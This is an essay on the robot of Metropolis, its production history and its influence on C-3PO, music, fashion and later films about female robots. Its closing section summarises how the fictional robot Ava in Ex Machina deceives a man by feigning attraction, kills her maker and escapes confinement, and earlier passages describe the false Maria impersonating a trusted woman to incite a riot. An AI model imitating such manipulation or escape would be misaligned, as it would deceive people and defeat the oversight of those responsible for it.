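# The Metropolis robot in later fiction and in fears about AI

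## The machine-woman in the novel and the film, 1926 to 1927

The Maschinenmensch (German for "machine-human") is the robot in *Metropolis*, which the German writer Thea von Harbou published as a novel in 1926. Her husband, Fritz Lang, directed the film from a script they wrote together, and it opened in Berlin on 10 January 1927. In the film, an inventor called Rotwang builds a metal robot in the shape of a woman, and the ruler of the city has him give it the face and body of Maria, a young woman whom the workers trust. The disguised robot, usually called the false Maria, incites the workers to wreck the machines that keep their homes dry, and they eventually burn it at the stake.

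Film-makers and musicians have borrowed the robot's metal body, which inspired C-3PO in *Star Wars*. Writers on technology have compared its copied human face to deepfakes, which are images, videos or voices made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. Many of these people knew the film only in cut or incomplete versions, which were what the public saw for more than eighty years after 1927. The lost scenes included the ones that explain why the robot acts as it does.

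### Two authors, one story

Von Harbou was a bestselling novelist and former stage actress who co-wrote all of Lang's films from 1921 to 1932. *Close-up on the robot of Metropolis, Fritz Lang, 1926* (2011), a study by the Cinémathèque française, the Paris film archive that owns a copy of the robot, describes how the two worked on the screenplay and novel. In June 1924 a trade paper reported that they were completing the screenplay. When Lang travelled to the United States that autumn, von Harbou stayed in Germany and kept working on the script. She wrote the novel alongside it because it was common practice to publish a newspaper serial to go with a film.

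The serial began in August 1926, although Weimar Cinema, an online dossier on the film, dates it to 1925. Standard Ebooks' *Metropolis*, a free edition of the novel, also gives 1926. If August 1926 is right, Lang was still shooting when the first instalment appeared, since he filmed from 22 May 1925 to 30 October 1926. Neither work is therefore an adaptation of the other in the usual sense.

Lang later said that the idea came to him when he first saw Manhattan at night, in October 1924. *The Myth of its Origins, The Origins of its Myths*, a chapter on how the film came about, shows that he and von Harbou had by then had the concept in mind for nearly a year, and that the producer Erich Pommer had mentioned it in public that January. The Cinémathèque française thinks it impossible to say precisely who invented what, but it credits von Harbou with the romance and the moral of reconciliation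 between the classes, and Lang with the architecture and the themes of fate and death. This is a sensible guess based on their tastes. Lang is a poor witness because he later said that he detested the film and wanted no part of its politics.

### The robot's story

Joh Fredersen rules Metropolis from a tower, and the workers who run its machines live underground. Years earlier, he and Rotwang had loved the same woman, Hel. She left Rotwang for Fredersen and died giving birth to their son, Freder. In the complete film, Rotwang builds his machine to bring her back.

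Meanwhile, Maria has been gathering the workers in the catacombs and telling them to wait for a mediator between the "brain" that plans the city and the "hands" that build it. Fredersen fears her influence. He orders Rotwang to put her face on the robot and send it down to deceive the workers and discredit her. Rotwang kidnaps Maria and makes the copy. The false Maria deceives the workers, who destroy the Heart Machine that powers the city. Water pours into the underground streets where they have left their children. The real Maria and Freder get the children out. The workers, who know only that a disaster has happened, seize the false Maria and burn it. Rotwang, who has gone mad, chases the real Maria across the cathedral roof and falls to his death. Freder then makes peace between his father and the workers.

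The deception is easiest to follow in the English text of the novel, *Metropolis* (von Harbou, 1927), which gives the robot's speech in full. Before the robot speaks, the workers have told the real Maria "You are like gold to us", and she has told them not to fight. She then vanishes into Rotwang's house, and no message or mediator comes. Rotwang tells her that where a thousand men once murmured, there are now ten thousand, all longing for a fight. They still lack permission from Maria, who has been holding them back.

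The false Maria starts by asking the crowd who drinks water and who drinks wine, and who wears blue linen and who wears white silk. They shout answers that are true within the story. The robot then calls the men fools for feeding the machines with their own bodies, and tells them to kill the machines and take what the masters have. Its description of the workers' lives is almost entirely accurate, but the robot deceives them about who is speaking and on whose behalf.

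Freder, at the back of the vault, shouts that this is not Maria, because "Maria preaches peace—and not murder". He has already felt that something is wrong with the mouth and the voice, but the argument he makes aloud rests on what she says. It is a good argument, and it fails because the crowd judges both speakers by who they appear to be. The false Maria points at him and calls out that he is Joh Fredersen's son. His coat has slipped, the crowd sees the white silk of the ruling class beneath it, and a man attacks him with a knife. A worker named Georgi steps in front of Freder and is stabbed instead.

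Freder does not reliably recognize the impostor either. Earlier in the novel he finds the machine in his father's arms, takes it for Maria and tries to strangle his father. His father afterwards gives his word that there had been no "living soul" in the room, which is literally true, and Freder concludes that he has gone mad. Later a friend tells him that people have seen the girl at Rotwang's window and, at the same hour, dancing in Yoshiwara, the city's pleasure house. This nearly proves that there are two Marias, but Freder refuses to believe it. He works out the truth only when he hears the machine preach the opposite of what Maria preaches.

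In Lang's film, Brigitte Helm played the robot and both Marias. As the false Maria, she has dark rings around her eyes, moves in jerks and wears a mocking smile. The Cinémathèque française interprets these as signals to help the viewer tell the two women apart. The workers in the catacombs see the same face as the viewer but don't notice the difference.

### Who gives the orders

In the complete film, Rotwang cheats Fredersen, as the art historian Keazor (2020) explains in *Faszinierende Zwitter* ("Fascinating Hybrids"). Fredersen wants the copy to act as a provocateur so that he can regain control of the workers. Rotwang, who made the robot, wants revenge for Hel. He secretly tells it to stir up both the workers and the city's elite until between them they destroy Metropolis, Fredersen's life's work, and the robot obeys him.

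In von Harbou's novel, the culprit is Fredersen, who wills the catastrophe himself. Rotwang tells the captive Maria that "the mouth of Joh Fredersen speaks" out of her double. When the crowd reaches the Heart-machine and its guard refuses to open the door, Fredersen gives the password over the signal system and orders him to surrender the machine. The rioters drag the guard away and forget about the machine. The false Maria stays behind alone and pushes the lever from "Safety" to "12", a setting nobody has ever used, and the machines of the whole city run so fast that they destroy themselves. Fredersen later tells his son that he wanted the city ruined so that Freder could rebuild it and redeem its people. Rotwang wavers and offers to take Maria to the workers so that she can expose the copy, but Fredersen, who has come in unseen, seizes him by the throat.

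In both versions a man wants the disaster and the machine carries it out. In the film he is a vengeful inventor, Rotwang, and in the novel he is the ruler, Fredersen, who has a monstrous plan for his son. Yet writers who know the restored film still describe the robot as escaping control. Keazor writes that it slips further and further out of control as it follows Rotwang's order, and the Cinémathèque française groups it with earlier screen creatures that escape their makers, such as the clay giant of *The Golem* (1920). Neither names a scene in which it disobeys. The closest is in the novel, when the unfinished machine topples towards Fredersen and Rotwang scolds it as "too violent", then boasts that it is implicitly obedient. It is hard to find a rebellion here, and when Fredersen loses control in the film, he loses it to Rotwang.

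The cuts made to *Metropolis* are probably one reason people see its robot as a runaway machine. The film cost about 5 million Reichsmarks, four times its budget, and the studio, Ufa, was short of money well before it was finished. In December 1925, while Lang was still shooting, Ufa borrowed 4 million dollars from Paramount and Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer, which gained a say in the film's release abroad. In December 1926, before the film had opened in Berlin, Paramount decided to shorten it for Americans. It gave the job to the playwright Channing Pollock, who removed about a quarter of the footage, rewrote the title cards and took out every reference to Hel. When the long version did poorly in Berlin, a German recut close to Pollock's replaced it. According to *Weimar Cinema*, this recut remained the only version available for nearly forty years.

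| Version | Length | Hel and Rotwang's revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin premiere, 10 January 1927 | 4,189 metres (153 minutes) | Present |
| New York, 6 March 1927 | 3,100 metres | Hel gone |
| London, 21 March 1927 | 3,050 metres | Hel gone |
| German re-release, August 1927 | 3,214 metres | Hel gone |
| Digital restoration, 2001 | 124 minutes | Stills and summaries in place of lost scenes |
| Restoration, February 2010 | 149 minutes | Nearly all back; about five minutes still missing |

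Without Hel, Rotwang has no grudge, and there is no reason for the robot to be a woman or to turn on Fredersen. In the shortened versions, Rotwang comes across as an evil genius in the ruler's service who builds a machine to replace the workers. One incomplete version explains the ruin of the city by having Rotwang lose control of his creation, while others leave the robot's behaviour unexplained.

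Archivists first pieced the story back together from documents. Von Harbou's script turned up in 1979, a list of the original title cards in 1980 and albums of production photographs in 1983. The missing footage took longer to find. An Argentine distributor, Adolfo Z. Wilson, had seen the full film in Berlin in January 1927 and taken a print home to Buenos Aires. Film clubs there showed it until the 1960s without anybody noticing that it was longer than the others. In 2008 the city's Museo del Cine found that it held a worn 16mm copy of this print, with about 25 minutes that no other version had. Restorers added these to the version that premiered at the Berlin film festival in February 2010. That version includes Fredersen's discovery of the monument to Hel and a scene in which Rotwang tells the robot to bring down Fredersen and his city.

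### Glass on the page, metal on the screen

The machine in von Harbou's novel looks different from the one in the film stills. Its body seems made of crystal, with silver bones shining through it, and its skin is cold and bloodless. It has no face yet, only a roughly shaped lump with eyes that look painted on closed lids. It can already talk, "in a voice full of a horrible tenderness", and laugh on command. When Fredersen asks what it is, Rotwang offers him a choice of names, "Futura" or "Parody", and then adds "delusion". Fredersen is annoyed because he ordered machine men to work his machines and has no use for a woman or a plaything, but Rotwang replies that she is a tool.

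Hel is in the novel too, as a dead woman whom both men still love and as a huge stone head behind a curtain, but Rotwang does not build the machine to replace her. The robot's original purpose in Pollock's cut, as a mechanical substitute for the workforce, is therefore closer to von Harbou's novel than its purpose in Lang's finished film.

A transparent woman was beyond the practical effects of 1926, and on screen the figure became opaque, metallic and silent. It sits motionless on a lit platform until Rotwang gestures, then rises and walks stiffly forward. The sculptor Walter Schulze-Mittendorff made it as a costume. Helm had to stand, walk and sit in it, which ruled out real metal, but by chance Schulze-Mittendorff found a sample of wood putty, a paste that hardens in air and can then be worked like wood. According to his account, which the Cinémathèque française reprints, he took a plaster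 cast of Helm's body and cut pieces of sacking to fit it like a suit of armour. He coated them with about two millimetres of putty, flattened with a kitchen rolling pin, and laid them over the cast to set. He then polished the parts, added the mechanical details and sprayed on a lacquer mixed with silvered bronze. The work took four weeks. Helm could barely breathe inside the costume and saw through two tiny holes.

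The crew created the robot's change from metal to flesh entirely in the camera. They filmed the robot alone, wound the film back, and exposed it repeatedly to add the rings of light that travel up and down the body.

Several older works influenced the machine-woman, some more certainly than others. The archive's firmest claim is for *The Future Eve* (1886), a novel by the French writer Villiers de L'Isle-Adam about Hadaly, an artificial double made to improve on a beautiful woman whose mind disappoints. The study calls Hadaly the physical and psychological model for the robot, and both plots center on a manufactured copy of a particular living woman. It also names Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, for the creator whose creature outstrips him, and *R.U.R.*, the play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek that introduced the word "robot" and in which the robots wipe out humanity. Lang was a keen reader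 of such fiction, so these influences are likely.

The source of the robot's face is uncertain. Schulze-Mittendorff admitted that existing paintings and sculptures had inspired him but never said which. The archive sees an "obvious ancestor" in a 1923 mask by Oskar Schlemmer, which has a polished metal face, heavy brow and prominent cheekbones, and it finds similar features in a Rudolf Belling sculpture from the same year. The likeness may be strong, but Schulze-Mittendorff left no sketches of the robot that could confirm Schlemmer's influence, so the case for it rests on a resemblance that later viewers have noticed.

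The costume has disappeared. The real fire the crew lit for the burning scene may have damaged it, and in 1926 hardly anyone thought of keeping a used prop. In 1970 Lotte Eisner, head curator at the Cinémathèque, commissioned a replica from Schulze-Mittendorff, who was in his late seventies and worked only from memory and photographs from the film. He no longer had to leave room for an actress inside, and he made the new robot slimmer, with a gentler expression and duller eyes. The replica has been on display in a Paris museum since 1972.

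## How the robot's design reached C-3PO and popular music

Because the costume had vanished, people could see the robot only on screen or in photographs for more than forty years after the shoot. Film-makers did little with the design in that time. According to the Cinémathèque française, robots stayed rare in films until the 1960s and generally looked like tin cans. Gort, the giant in *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951), is an exception, with a smooth and roughly human outline. But Robby, the robot in *Forbidden Planet* (1956), has a bulbous body, stout legs and a transparent dome for a head, and looks nothing like Rotwang's machine.

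The replica that Lotte Eisner ordered from Walter Schulze-Mittendorff went on show on 14 June 1972, at the opening of an exhibition on 75 years of world cinema in the Palais de Chaillot. The exhibition did so well that it became a permanent museum. Visitors could now see the robot's back, which the film never shows and the sculptor covered with small ridges like the air vents of a motor. In 1994 the Louvre commissioned five resin casts, four of which went to private collectors. A roof fire closed the museum in 1997, and the robot went into storage until the museum reopened elsewhere in Paris in 2005.

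Kropserkel, a Toronto firm that makes replicas of the robot, dates Eisner's request to 1964. The Cinémathèque's date of April 1970 is more believable because the Cinémathèque placed the order and connects it to a particular exhibition. Kropserkel built its own replica in 2016. The Science Museum Group's record for that replica, *Replica of 'Maria' Robot from Fritz Lang's 1927 Film*, mentions "original drawings" in the sculptor's archive. The sculptor's daughter said he made no drawings in 1926, so these may be later ones.

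There is no sign that the Paris replica influenced C-3PO, though it appeared only two years before work on the character began. In their recollections, C-3PO's illustrator and the actor who wore the costume both connect the design to Lang's film, which was still circulating in its shortened form.

### From Lucas's request to the finished costume

C-3PO is the gold, human-shaped robot in *Star Wars* (1977), a translator and expert in etiquette. George Lucas, the film's writer and director, hired the illustrator Ralph McQuarrie to design its characters and places. In a 1978 interview, McQuarrie recalled that Lucas "was specifically after a Metropolis type figure", while McQuarrie wanted the robot to be very elegant and "distinctly male". The costume makers had to enlarge the joints, but McQuarrie thought they had kept the streamlined look.

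This passage now circulates in reposts such as Feeling Listless' *The Titlebar Archive*, which a blogger posted when McQuarrie died in 2012, copying it from an archive of interviews on the artist's official website. The interview probably first appeared in *Mediascene*, a magazine published by the comics artist Jim Steranko. The interviewer is identified only as "MS", which fits the magazine's name, and a bookseller's listing on Biblio, *MEDIASCENE Magazine #30 (March/April, 1978)*, describes the issue as containing the first interview with McQuarrie.

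A second text, which may be a year older, describes the "beautiful robot" in Lang's film as the inspiration for C-3PO, which Lucas wanted to look more male than female. It appears in *The StarWars portfolio by Ralph McQuarrie* (1998), a web page about his painting of the two robots, but the wording probably comes from a set of 21 prints that Ballantine Books published in 1977. Limited Runs' *Star Wars Portfolio*, a dealer's listing for the set, credits the notes to Carol Wikarska, the director of publications for *Star Wars*, so she probably wrote the sentence. The information may well have come from McQuarrie, though. In James Floyd's interview *Celebrating a Master* (2016), an editor of a collection of McQuarrie's art explains that Lucasfilm's publishing staff prepared the portfolios by recording conversations with him on tape.

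If so, both accounts come from the same man, but they disagree about who wanted the robot to be male. Perhaps both McQuarrie and Lucas did. Graphic Engine's *Remembering Ralph McQuarrie* points out that McQuarrie never claimed sole credit for the look of *Star Wars*, which he developed in consultation with Lucas. The accounts agree on the debt to *Metropolis*, and an artist naming his model within a year of *Star Wars*'s release is very strong evidence of influence. The evidence for Lucas's request is weaker because it is second-hand. In his remarks in Smithsonian magazine's *How Anthony Daniels Gives C-3PO an Unlikely Dash of Humanity*, Lucas wants "a kind of human robot" and compares C-3PO to a public relations man, but does not mention Lang.

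The date of the first sketches is also uncertain, because McQuarrie dated very little of his work. The University of Illinois Library's *Making of Star Wars Timeline* gives 1 November 1974 for his first concept art. Kitbashed, a website about the making of the film, also dates his hiring by Lucasfilm to that November but gives January 1975 as the start of his work, which would rule out any sketches from 1974. The earlier date is more likely, because an editor of the art collection who knew McQuarrie and had some of his daily calendars to work from also puts the start in November 1974.

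The Lucas Museum's painting *Artoo and Threepio leave the pod in the desert* is dated 31 January 1975. It shows C-3PO and his companion R2-D2 on a desert planet. McQuarrie based the landscape on a photograph of the Oregon coast, replacing the sea with sand dunes. C-3PO is much slimmer than in the finished film. McQuarrie first gave the robot a more human face and visible stomach muscles, then painted over them because Lucas wanted something more mechanical. Even so, the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences considers the design in the painting closer to *Metropolis* than to *Star Wars*.

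The painting also helped to recruit the actor Anthony Daniels, who had trained in mime. He had little interest in playing a robot when he met Lucas in November 1975, but changed his mind when he saw the figure's forlorn expression. Daniels described how the costume was made in a video for the magazine *WIRED*, which Collectors Hype's *Every C-3PO Costume Explained By Anthony Daniels Via WIRED* (2020) dates to 1 April 2020. Cheat Sheet quotes him as saying that the crew at Elstree Studios near London covered him in plaster, with straws up his nose so that he could breathe. The sculptor Liz Moore then spent several weeks building up the robot's shape in grey clay on the cast of his body. Schulze-Mittendorff had also started from a plaster cast of his performer, but this does not prove that his robot influenced the C-3PO costume, because casting the performer is a sensible way to make a rigid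 suit that a person can wear.

Daniels says that the "little lines and curlicues and shapes" on the costume were a reference to Lang's film. He is a useful witness to this stage because he was in the studio on most days while Moore and her colleagues tried pieces on him. He is less reliable about Lucas's original idea, since McQuarrie had painted the robot ten months before Daniels joined. He also misremembers when Moore died. In a remark quoted in *Liz Moore (sculptor)*, a biographical page, he says she died before filming had really begun, but she died in a road accident on 13 August 1976, four weeks after the main shoot ended.

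*1975-6*, a page on the construction of R2-D2, credits C-3PO's casing to both Moore and the art director Norman Reynolds. They had to make the body and joints larger than McQuarrie had drawn them so that a person could move inside. Daniels still found it hard to move, and he jokes that he and the original performer have this in common.

### What C-3PO kept and what he lost

| Feature | Robot in *Metropolis* | C-3PO in *Star Wars* (1977) |
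|---|---|---|
| Body | Human-shaped, with a metallic shell | Human-shaped, with a gold shell |
| Face | Fixed mask with a heavy brow | Fixed mask with sculpted brows and lit eyes |
| Surface | Art Deco lines, in the geometric style of the 1920s | Similar lines, which Daniels calls a reference to Lang |
| Sex | Female figure | Male figure and voice |
| Proportions | Close to the actress's body | Thicker, with enlarged joints |
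| Speech | Silent until it becomes the false Maria | Talks almost constantly |
| Role | Substitute for Hel, then provocateur | Translator and servant |
| Temperament | Obedient as metal, mocking as Maria | Timid, fussy and loyal |

Most of what C-3PO takes from the robot comes from its metal form, before Rotwang gives it a human face. The robot does its damage only after that change. C-3PO never changes this way, so he has the metal body without the deception. Anyone who meets him can see at once that he is a machine.

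C-3PO's fixed face is also used differently, to show the audience what he feels. Anthony Daniels, who plays him, calls it a "wonderful blank, beautiful mask" on which he can place an emotion through the angle of the chin or the position of the fingertips. That emotion is usually fear, which the film plays for laughs. The Cinémathèque française describes C-3PO's personality as diametrically opposed to that of Lang's robot.

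C-3PO lies to save his friends in the 1977 film, but he does not impersonate anyone. When stormtroopers find him hiding aboard the Death Star, the enemy's space station, he pretends that intruders have locked him up and sends the soldiers to the prison level to catch them. He then gets away by claiming that R2-D2 needs repairs. *Heir to the Empire*, a *Star Wars* novel from 1991, comes closer to the false Maria. In it, Lando Calrissian, one of the heroes, reprograms C-3PO to speak in Princess Leia's voice so that the enemy will not notice she has gone, but the enemy sees through the trick.

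People have attached newer worries to C-3PO despite his benign face. Smithsonian magazine's profile of Daniels, published around the fortieth anniversary of *Star Wars*, raised the question of whether C-3PO would look so friendly if he came for the reader's job. That worry is close to the fear in the shortened *Metropolis*, in which Rotwang builds the robot to replace the workers, and has little to do with the fear of a machine that passes for somebody else.

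### Songs, videos and clothes

Musicians often acknowledged the film openly, so its influence on them is easier to establish, though what they took from it varies a good deal. The German electronic group Kraftwerk put a track called "Metropolis", a clear reference to Lang's film, on their 1978 album *The Man-Machine*. The album's German title, *Die Mensch-Maschine*, nearly reverses the film's word for the robot. The rest of the album does not necessarily come from Lang, however. The sleeve credits the Russian artist El Lissitzky as its inspiration, and the robots in Kraftwerk's act are the four musicians themselves, not impostors like the film's robot.

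Queen's video for "Radio Ga Ga" (1984) includes footage from *Metropolis* and ends with a written thank-you to the film. The song is about missing the great days of radio and has no connection to the false Maria's deception. In the same year, the Italian producer Giorgio Moroder released a version of the film with tinted images and a soundtrack of new pop songs, including one by Queen's singer, Freddie Mercury. This version brought the robot to people who might never have sat through a silent film.

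The American singer Janelle Monáe did more with the story. *Metropolis: Suite I (The Chase)* (2007) introduces Cindi Mayweather, an android who falls in love with a human and must run because the authorities have ordered her destruction. In *The ArchAndroid* (2010), she becomes a saviour figure. The crowd in Lang's film burns a machine that really has wronged them, but Monáe makes the android an innocent heroine to whom the oppressed look for hope, much like the real Maria.

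In fashion, the robot's metal body matters more than the film's plot. Writers have often compared Thierry Mugler's 1995 robot suit, made of metal and clear plastic, with Lang's robot. The actress Zendaya wore one to the London premiere of *Dune: Part Two* in February 2024. The suit's clear panels show the wearer's skin, unlike the false Maria, whose human skin hides the machine.

### The Cybermen and the limits of resemblance

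The Cybermen, the emotionless villains of the British television series *Doctor Who*, grew out of a worry about replacement surgery rather than out of *Metropolis*. Their co-creator Kit Pedler, a medical scientist, was concerned about how much of a person could become artificial before nothing human remained. The Cybermen are therefore people who have turned themselves into machines, unlike the false Maria, who is a machine made to look like a person. They are sometimes included among the robot's descendants, probably because they are silver, blank-faced and shaped like people.

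The costumes are also weak evidence that the Cybermen came from Lang's robot. When the Cybermen first appeared, in 1966, they had cloth faces, bare human hands, large chest units and lamps on their heads. Later versions were sleeker and looked more like the robot, but a likeness that grew over the years is little help in showing where the idea began. A sketch or an interview in which Pedler or the costume designer, Sandra Reid, named *Metropolis* as a model would settle the matter, as McQuarrie's interview does for C-3PO.

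## Female robots on screen, from The Stepford Wives to Ex Machina and after

A gynoid is a humanoid robot made to look like a woman. C-3PO's designers borrowed the metallic look of Lang's gynoid but not its female form. Other film-makers created female robots that critics have often traced back to *Metropolis*, though most of these links are resemblances rather than evidence of influence. The designers of *Ex Machina* did have Lang's robot in mind, but they wanted to avoid copying it.

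### Why the robot is a woman

Much of the criticism goes back to *The Vamp and the Machine*, an essay by the literary scholar Andreas Huyssen from the winter of 1981–82. Huyssen asks why an inventor who wants to replace workers would build a woman. He answers that *Metropolis* joins the fear of technology to men's fear of female sexuality, and that burning the robot calms both.

Huyssen notes that eighteenth-century mechanics built automata that played the flute or the organ, and made male and female ones about equally often. He argues that writers started to imagine the artificial human as a woman once industrial machines began to frighten people. In his account, men found both women and machines alien and hard to control, so they could express their fear of one through the other. He names only four examples from a century of literature, the last of them Hadaly in *The Future Eve*, and *Frankenstein*'s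 creature is male, although he is flesh and not a machine. The evidence is stronger for Germany after the First World War. Hales (2010), in *Taming the technological shrew*, finds woman and machine merging in writing of the time well outside the cinema, and connects this to a backlash against new technology and the emancipated woman.

Huyssen's reading of *Metropolis* relies on scenes that earlier critics had called unnecessary. In the catacombs, Maria preaches patience while Fredersen watches through a hole in the wall. He backs away, orders a robot copy of her and clenches his fist. His reaction seems odd, since a ruler ought to welcome a preacher who keeps his workers quiet. Huyssen concludes that Fredersen is afraid of the feeling and tenderness that Maria represents. A plainer explanation, which Huyssen partly supplies, is that Fredersen hadn't known the catacombs existed, and secret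 meetings under a popular leader would worry any autocrat.

Huyssen thinks that in the laboratory scene Rotwang draws Maria's sexuality out of her and puts it into the machine, which would explain why she is enterprising before the transfer and needs rescuing after it. The robot then dances nearly naked for a room of men in evening dress, and Lang cuts to a montage of their staring eyes. For Huyssen, the men's looking creates the woman a second time. During the riot the workers' wives appear for the first time, in a frenzy, and the danger to the city begins to look female. When the crowd burns the robot, its skin disappears and the metal shows again. With the seductress gone, the machines no longer seem threatening, and workers and master can make peace.

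Huyssen had written that Lang felt no need to explain why the robot was female, and that this showed he was recycling an old pattern. The most damaging reply came from Enno Patalas, the archivist who did most to reconstruct the film. His *Metropolis, Scene 103* showed that Lang had explained it, in a scene the American editors removed. Patalas compared the score, which has 1,029 cues for the conductor, with the censor's list of title cards, some production photographs and von Harbou's script. From these he inferred a confrontation in front of a monument to Hel, in which Rotwang asks whether losing a hand is too great a sacrifice for re-creating her. In the shortened prints the actor still rages, but the new title cards have him boasting about a machine that never tires, so his expression doesn't match his words. The *New York Times* had defended the cut in 1927, arguing that the name "Hel"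 would make English-speaking audiences laugh.

Footage later found in Buenos Aires proved Patalas right, which removes one of Huyssen's premises but leaves much of his argument intact. Patalas agrees that the women in *Metropolis* are projections of male fantasies, and Huyssen's account of male control fits Rotwang well, since he builds an obedient replacement for the woman who left him. The half of Huyssen's argument about technology fits less well, because Rotwang acts out of grief and jealousy, which he could have felt in a city without machines.

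*Technology and the Construction of Gender in Fritz Lang's Metropolis* (2000) raises a different objection, that Huyssen tells the story almost entirely through men's anxieties. The rich men at the club see the robot as a sexual fantasy, but the workers see a leader who will help them fight intolerable conditions. Huyssen finds the wives hysterical, while the essay describes them as women taking part in public life for the first time in the film. The essay's argument draws on the theorist Donna Haraway, who saw the cyborg, a mixture of organism and machine, as a way out of fixed ideas about male and female.

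The essay makes a good point about the wives, but it also claims that the robot defies its programming and acts as "no one's tool". The complete film contradicts this, because Rotwang has secretly ordered the destruction. It is hard to celebrate the robot as a liberator when it carries out a jealous man's instructions and nearly drowns the workers' children. Film Obsessive's *Metropolis How Do You Solve a Problem Like Robot Maria* calls the robot psychopathic but says that "we root for her anyway", because she brings down an unjust society.

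### Replacement wives and replicants

*The Stepford Wives* (1975), Bryan Forbes's film of a 1972 novel by Ira Levin, is set in a Connecticut town where the wives seem strangely content with housework. Joanna, a newcomer, discovers that the husbands are replacing their wives with obedient robot copies. Potvin, writing fifty years after the film's release, considers it perhaps the only American studio film of the 1970s that can claim to be deliberately feminist horror. At the end, the men lure Joanna into a house with a recording of her children. Her double rises from a dressing table and comes towards her, twisting a pair of tights into a cord. In the next scene, the double glides through the supermarket, greeting the other wives.

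These robots, like the false Maria, are copies of particular living women, but Levin's known sources do not include *Metropolis*. According to *The Stepford Wives (1975)*, a page on a university website, he drew on Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock*, which mentions domestic robots, and on reports of the mechanical presidents at Disney's parks. He had also read the feminist writers Simone de Beauvoir and Betty Friedan. A personal web page is weak evidence by itself, but the plot supports the claim about Disney, since the man who devises the scheme used to work for the company, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Stepford Wives, The* (2017).

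Like Rotwang in *Metropolis*, the husbands in *The Stepford Wives* want a compliant machine in place of a woman with a will of her own. This is the closest likeness between the two stories, but Levin could hardly have taken it from the film. When he wrote his novel, *Metropolis* had been circulating for decades without the Hel storyline, and in von Harbou's book Rotwang doesn't build the machine to replace her. The resemblance is only partial, since Fredersen sends his copy out to cause trouble, while the men of Stepford want peace and quiet. The film of *The Stepford Wives* also fits Huyssen's theory awkwardly, because its horror comes from how docile the robots are.

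*Blade Runner* (1982), which Ridley Scott adapted from a novel by Philip K. Dick, is more closely connected to Lang, though mainly through its buildings. Paste's *How Blade Runner Made Metropolis' Sci-Fi Vision Immortal* names *Metropolis* and the drawings of the architect Antonio Sant'Elia as inspirations for the film's Los Angeles. It compares the manufacturer Tyrell's pyramid with Fredersen's tower, and a nightclub in the film with Yoshiwara. The article relies on the images and quotes nobody who worked on the film, but its case is convincing for the architecture.

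Comparing images can also mislead. Coulthart (2015) set shots from *Metropolis* and *Blade Runner* side by side and noticed that both films end with a struggle to the death on a roof. He also matched Harrison Ford's first appearance, reading a newspaper, with a similar shot in *Metropolis*. That shot comes from rediscovered footage that was missing from the versions in general circulation when Scott made his film, so the resemblance is almost certainly a coincidence.

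The replicants, the artificial people whom Ford's character hunts, clearly derive from Dick's androids, so their likeness to the false Maria is best treated as resemblance rather than influence. BFI's *Blade Runner (1982)* describes them as biologically engineered slaves, so the women among them are gynoids only in a loose sense. They pass for human so well that the police need a special test to identify them, whereas nobody in Lang's catacombs thinks of testing Maria. One replicant, Rachael, doesn't know what she is, so she deceives people without meaning to. The hunter falls in love with her, and by the end the audience is likely to be on the replicants' side. *Metropolis* gives its robot no such chance to win sympathy, and *Technology and the Construction of Gender in Fritz Lang’s Metropolis* points out that viewers never learn whether the false Maria can feel anything.

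### Keeping Metropolis out of Ava's design

That question is the subject of *Ex Machina* (2014), which Alex Garland wrote and directed. Nathan, a technology billionaire, brings a young programmer named Caleb to his remote house to decide whether Ava, a robot Nathan keeps locked up there, is conscious. In the standard Turing test, a judge talks to a hidden machine and tries to tell it from a person, but in this variation Caleb can see from the start that Ava is a machine.

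Garland wanted audiences to look at Ava without thinking of other films. In The Playlist's *Alex Garland Talks Lo-Fi Approach To ‘Ex Machina’*, he says the design work began with finding out what she could not look like. Gold metal recalled C-3PO, and white plastic recalled the film *I, Robot* or the robots in a Björk video. A metallic chest with a structured breast, he says, "immediately made you think of" *Metropolis*. He gave much the same list in PRI's *Ex Machina director Alex Garland says love your robot* (2018), an interview from the time of the film's release.

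Garland warns The Playlist that film-makers tend to invent tidy reasons after the fact, but the visual effects supervisor, Andrew Whitehurst, supports Garland's account. In Bishop (2015), *More human than human*, Whitehurst names C-3PO and "Maria from Metropolis" as looks to avoid. He banned everyone working on Ava, including himself, from looking at robots. They looked at human anatomy, racing-car suspensions and the smooth modernist sculptures of Constantin Brâncuși. In Edwards (2021), *The VFX of Ex Machina*, a reprint of a 2015 interview, Whitehurst adds bicycles and light aircraft, and suspects that the French comics artist Moebius influenced the design without anyone intending it.

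There is good evidence of an unusual connection with Lang's film. The designers recognized its robot in their own trial designs and removed the resemblance. Almost ninety years after Schulze-Mittendorff made that robot with wood putty, a metal breastplate on a female robot still reminded them of *Metropolis*.

The final design for Ava in *Ex Machina* lets viewers see into her body. Dezeen's *Hard shiny surfaces are for the bad guys* describes a partly transparent torso, limbs and skull with circuitry flashing inside. Alicia Vikander wore a mesh suit on set, and the effects team replaced much of her body with a digital one that followed her movements. Ardington (2015), in *Ex Machina Rigging Beneath The Surface*, explains that the digital figure had to withstand close scrutiny because audiences could see the mechanisms under the skin. Matching Vikander was harder when she was still than when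 she ran. Whitehurst says the most difficult shot shows Ava holding up a drawing and lasts 1,600 frames, or more than a minute.

Garland kept Vikander's face because he wanted its range of expression. He kept her human hands because replacing them digitally would have cost too much, and when she tried on gloves, he thought she looked as if she was about to punch someone. Ava has a woman's face and a machine's body at the same time, whereas Lang shows the machine and the woman one after the other in Metropolis.

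Ava resembles von Harbou's crystal machine more than Lang's robot, in her story as well as her materials. In the Project Gutenberg text of the novel, Rotwang admits that he has put off giving the machine a face because "Completion means setting free", and he doesn't want to let it go. As Fredersen leaves, the machine asks him to give it a face soon. Near the end of *Ex Machina*, Ava covers her own machinery with skin taken from Nathan's earlier robots, puts on a dress and walks out. The resemblance is striking, but Garland and Whitehurst don't mention the novel in these interviews, which therefore give no evidence that it influenced the film.

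### A deception with the machinery showing

The false Maria relies on the workers' trust in the real Maria, and she would lose it if they saw the metal underneath. Ava, in *Ex Machina*, isn't impersonating a real woman and doesn't have to hide that she is a machine. "The machine is presented clearly as a machine", the film's director, Alex Garland, says in WYPR's *More Fear of Human Intelligence Than Artificial Intelligence in Ex Machina* (2015).

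Ava still deceives Caleb about what she wants. She rightly warns him not to trust Nathan, but she also lets him believe that she is attracted to him. He arranges for the locked doors to open. Ava and another robot, Kyoko, kill Nathan, and Ava leaves Caleb trapped in the house. Unlike the false Maria, who manipulates a whole crowd at once, Ava manipulates one man over several private conversations. Nathan has made this easier by designing her face to suit Caleb's tastes, which he learned from the pornography Caleb viewed online.

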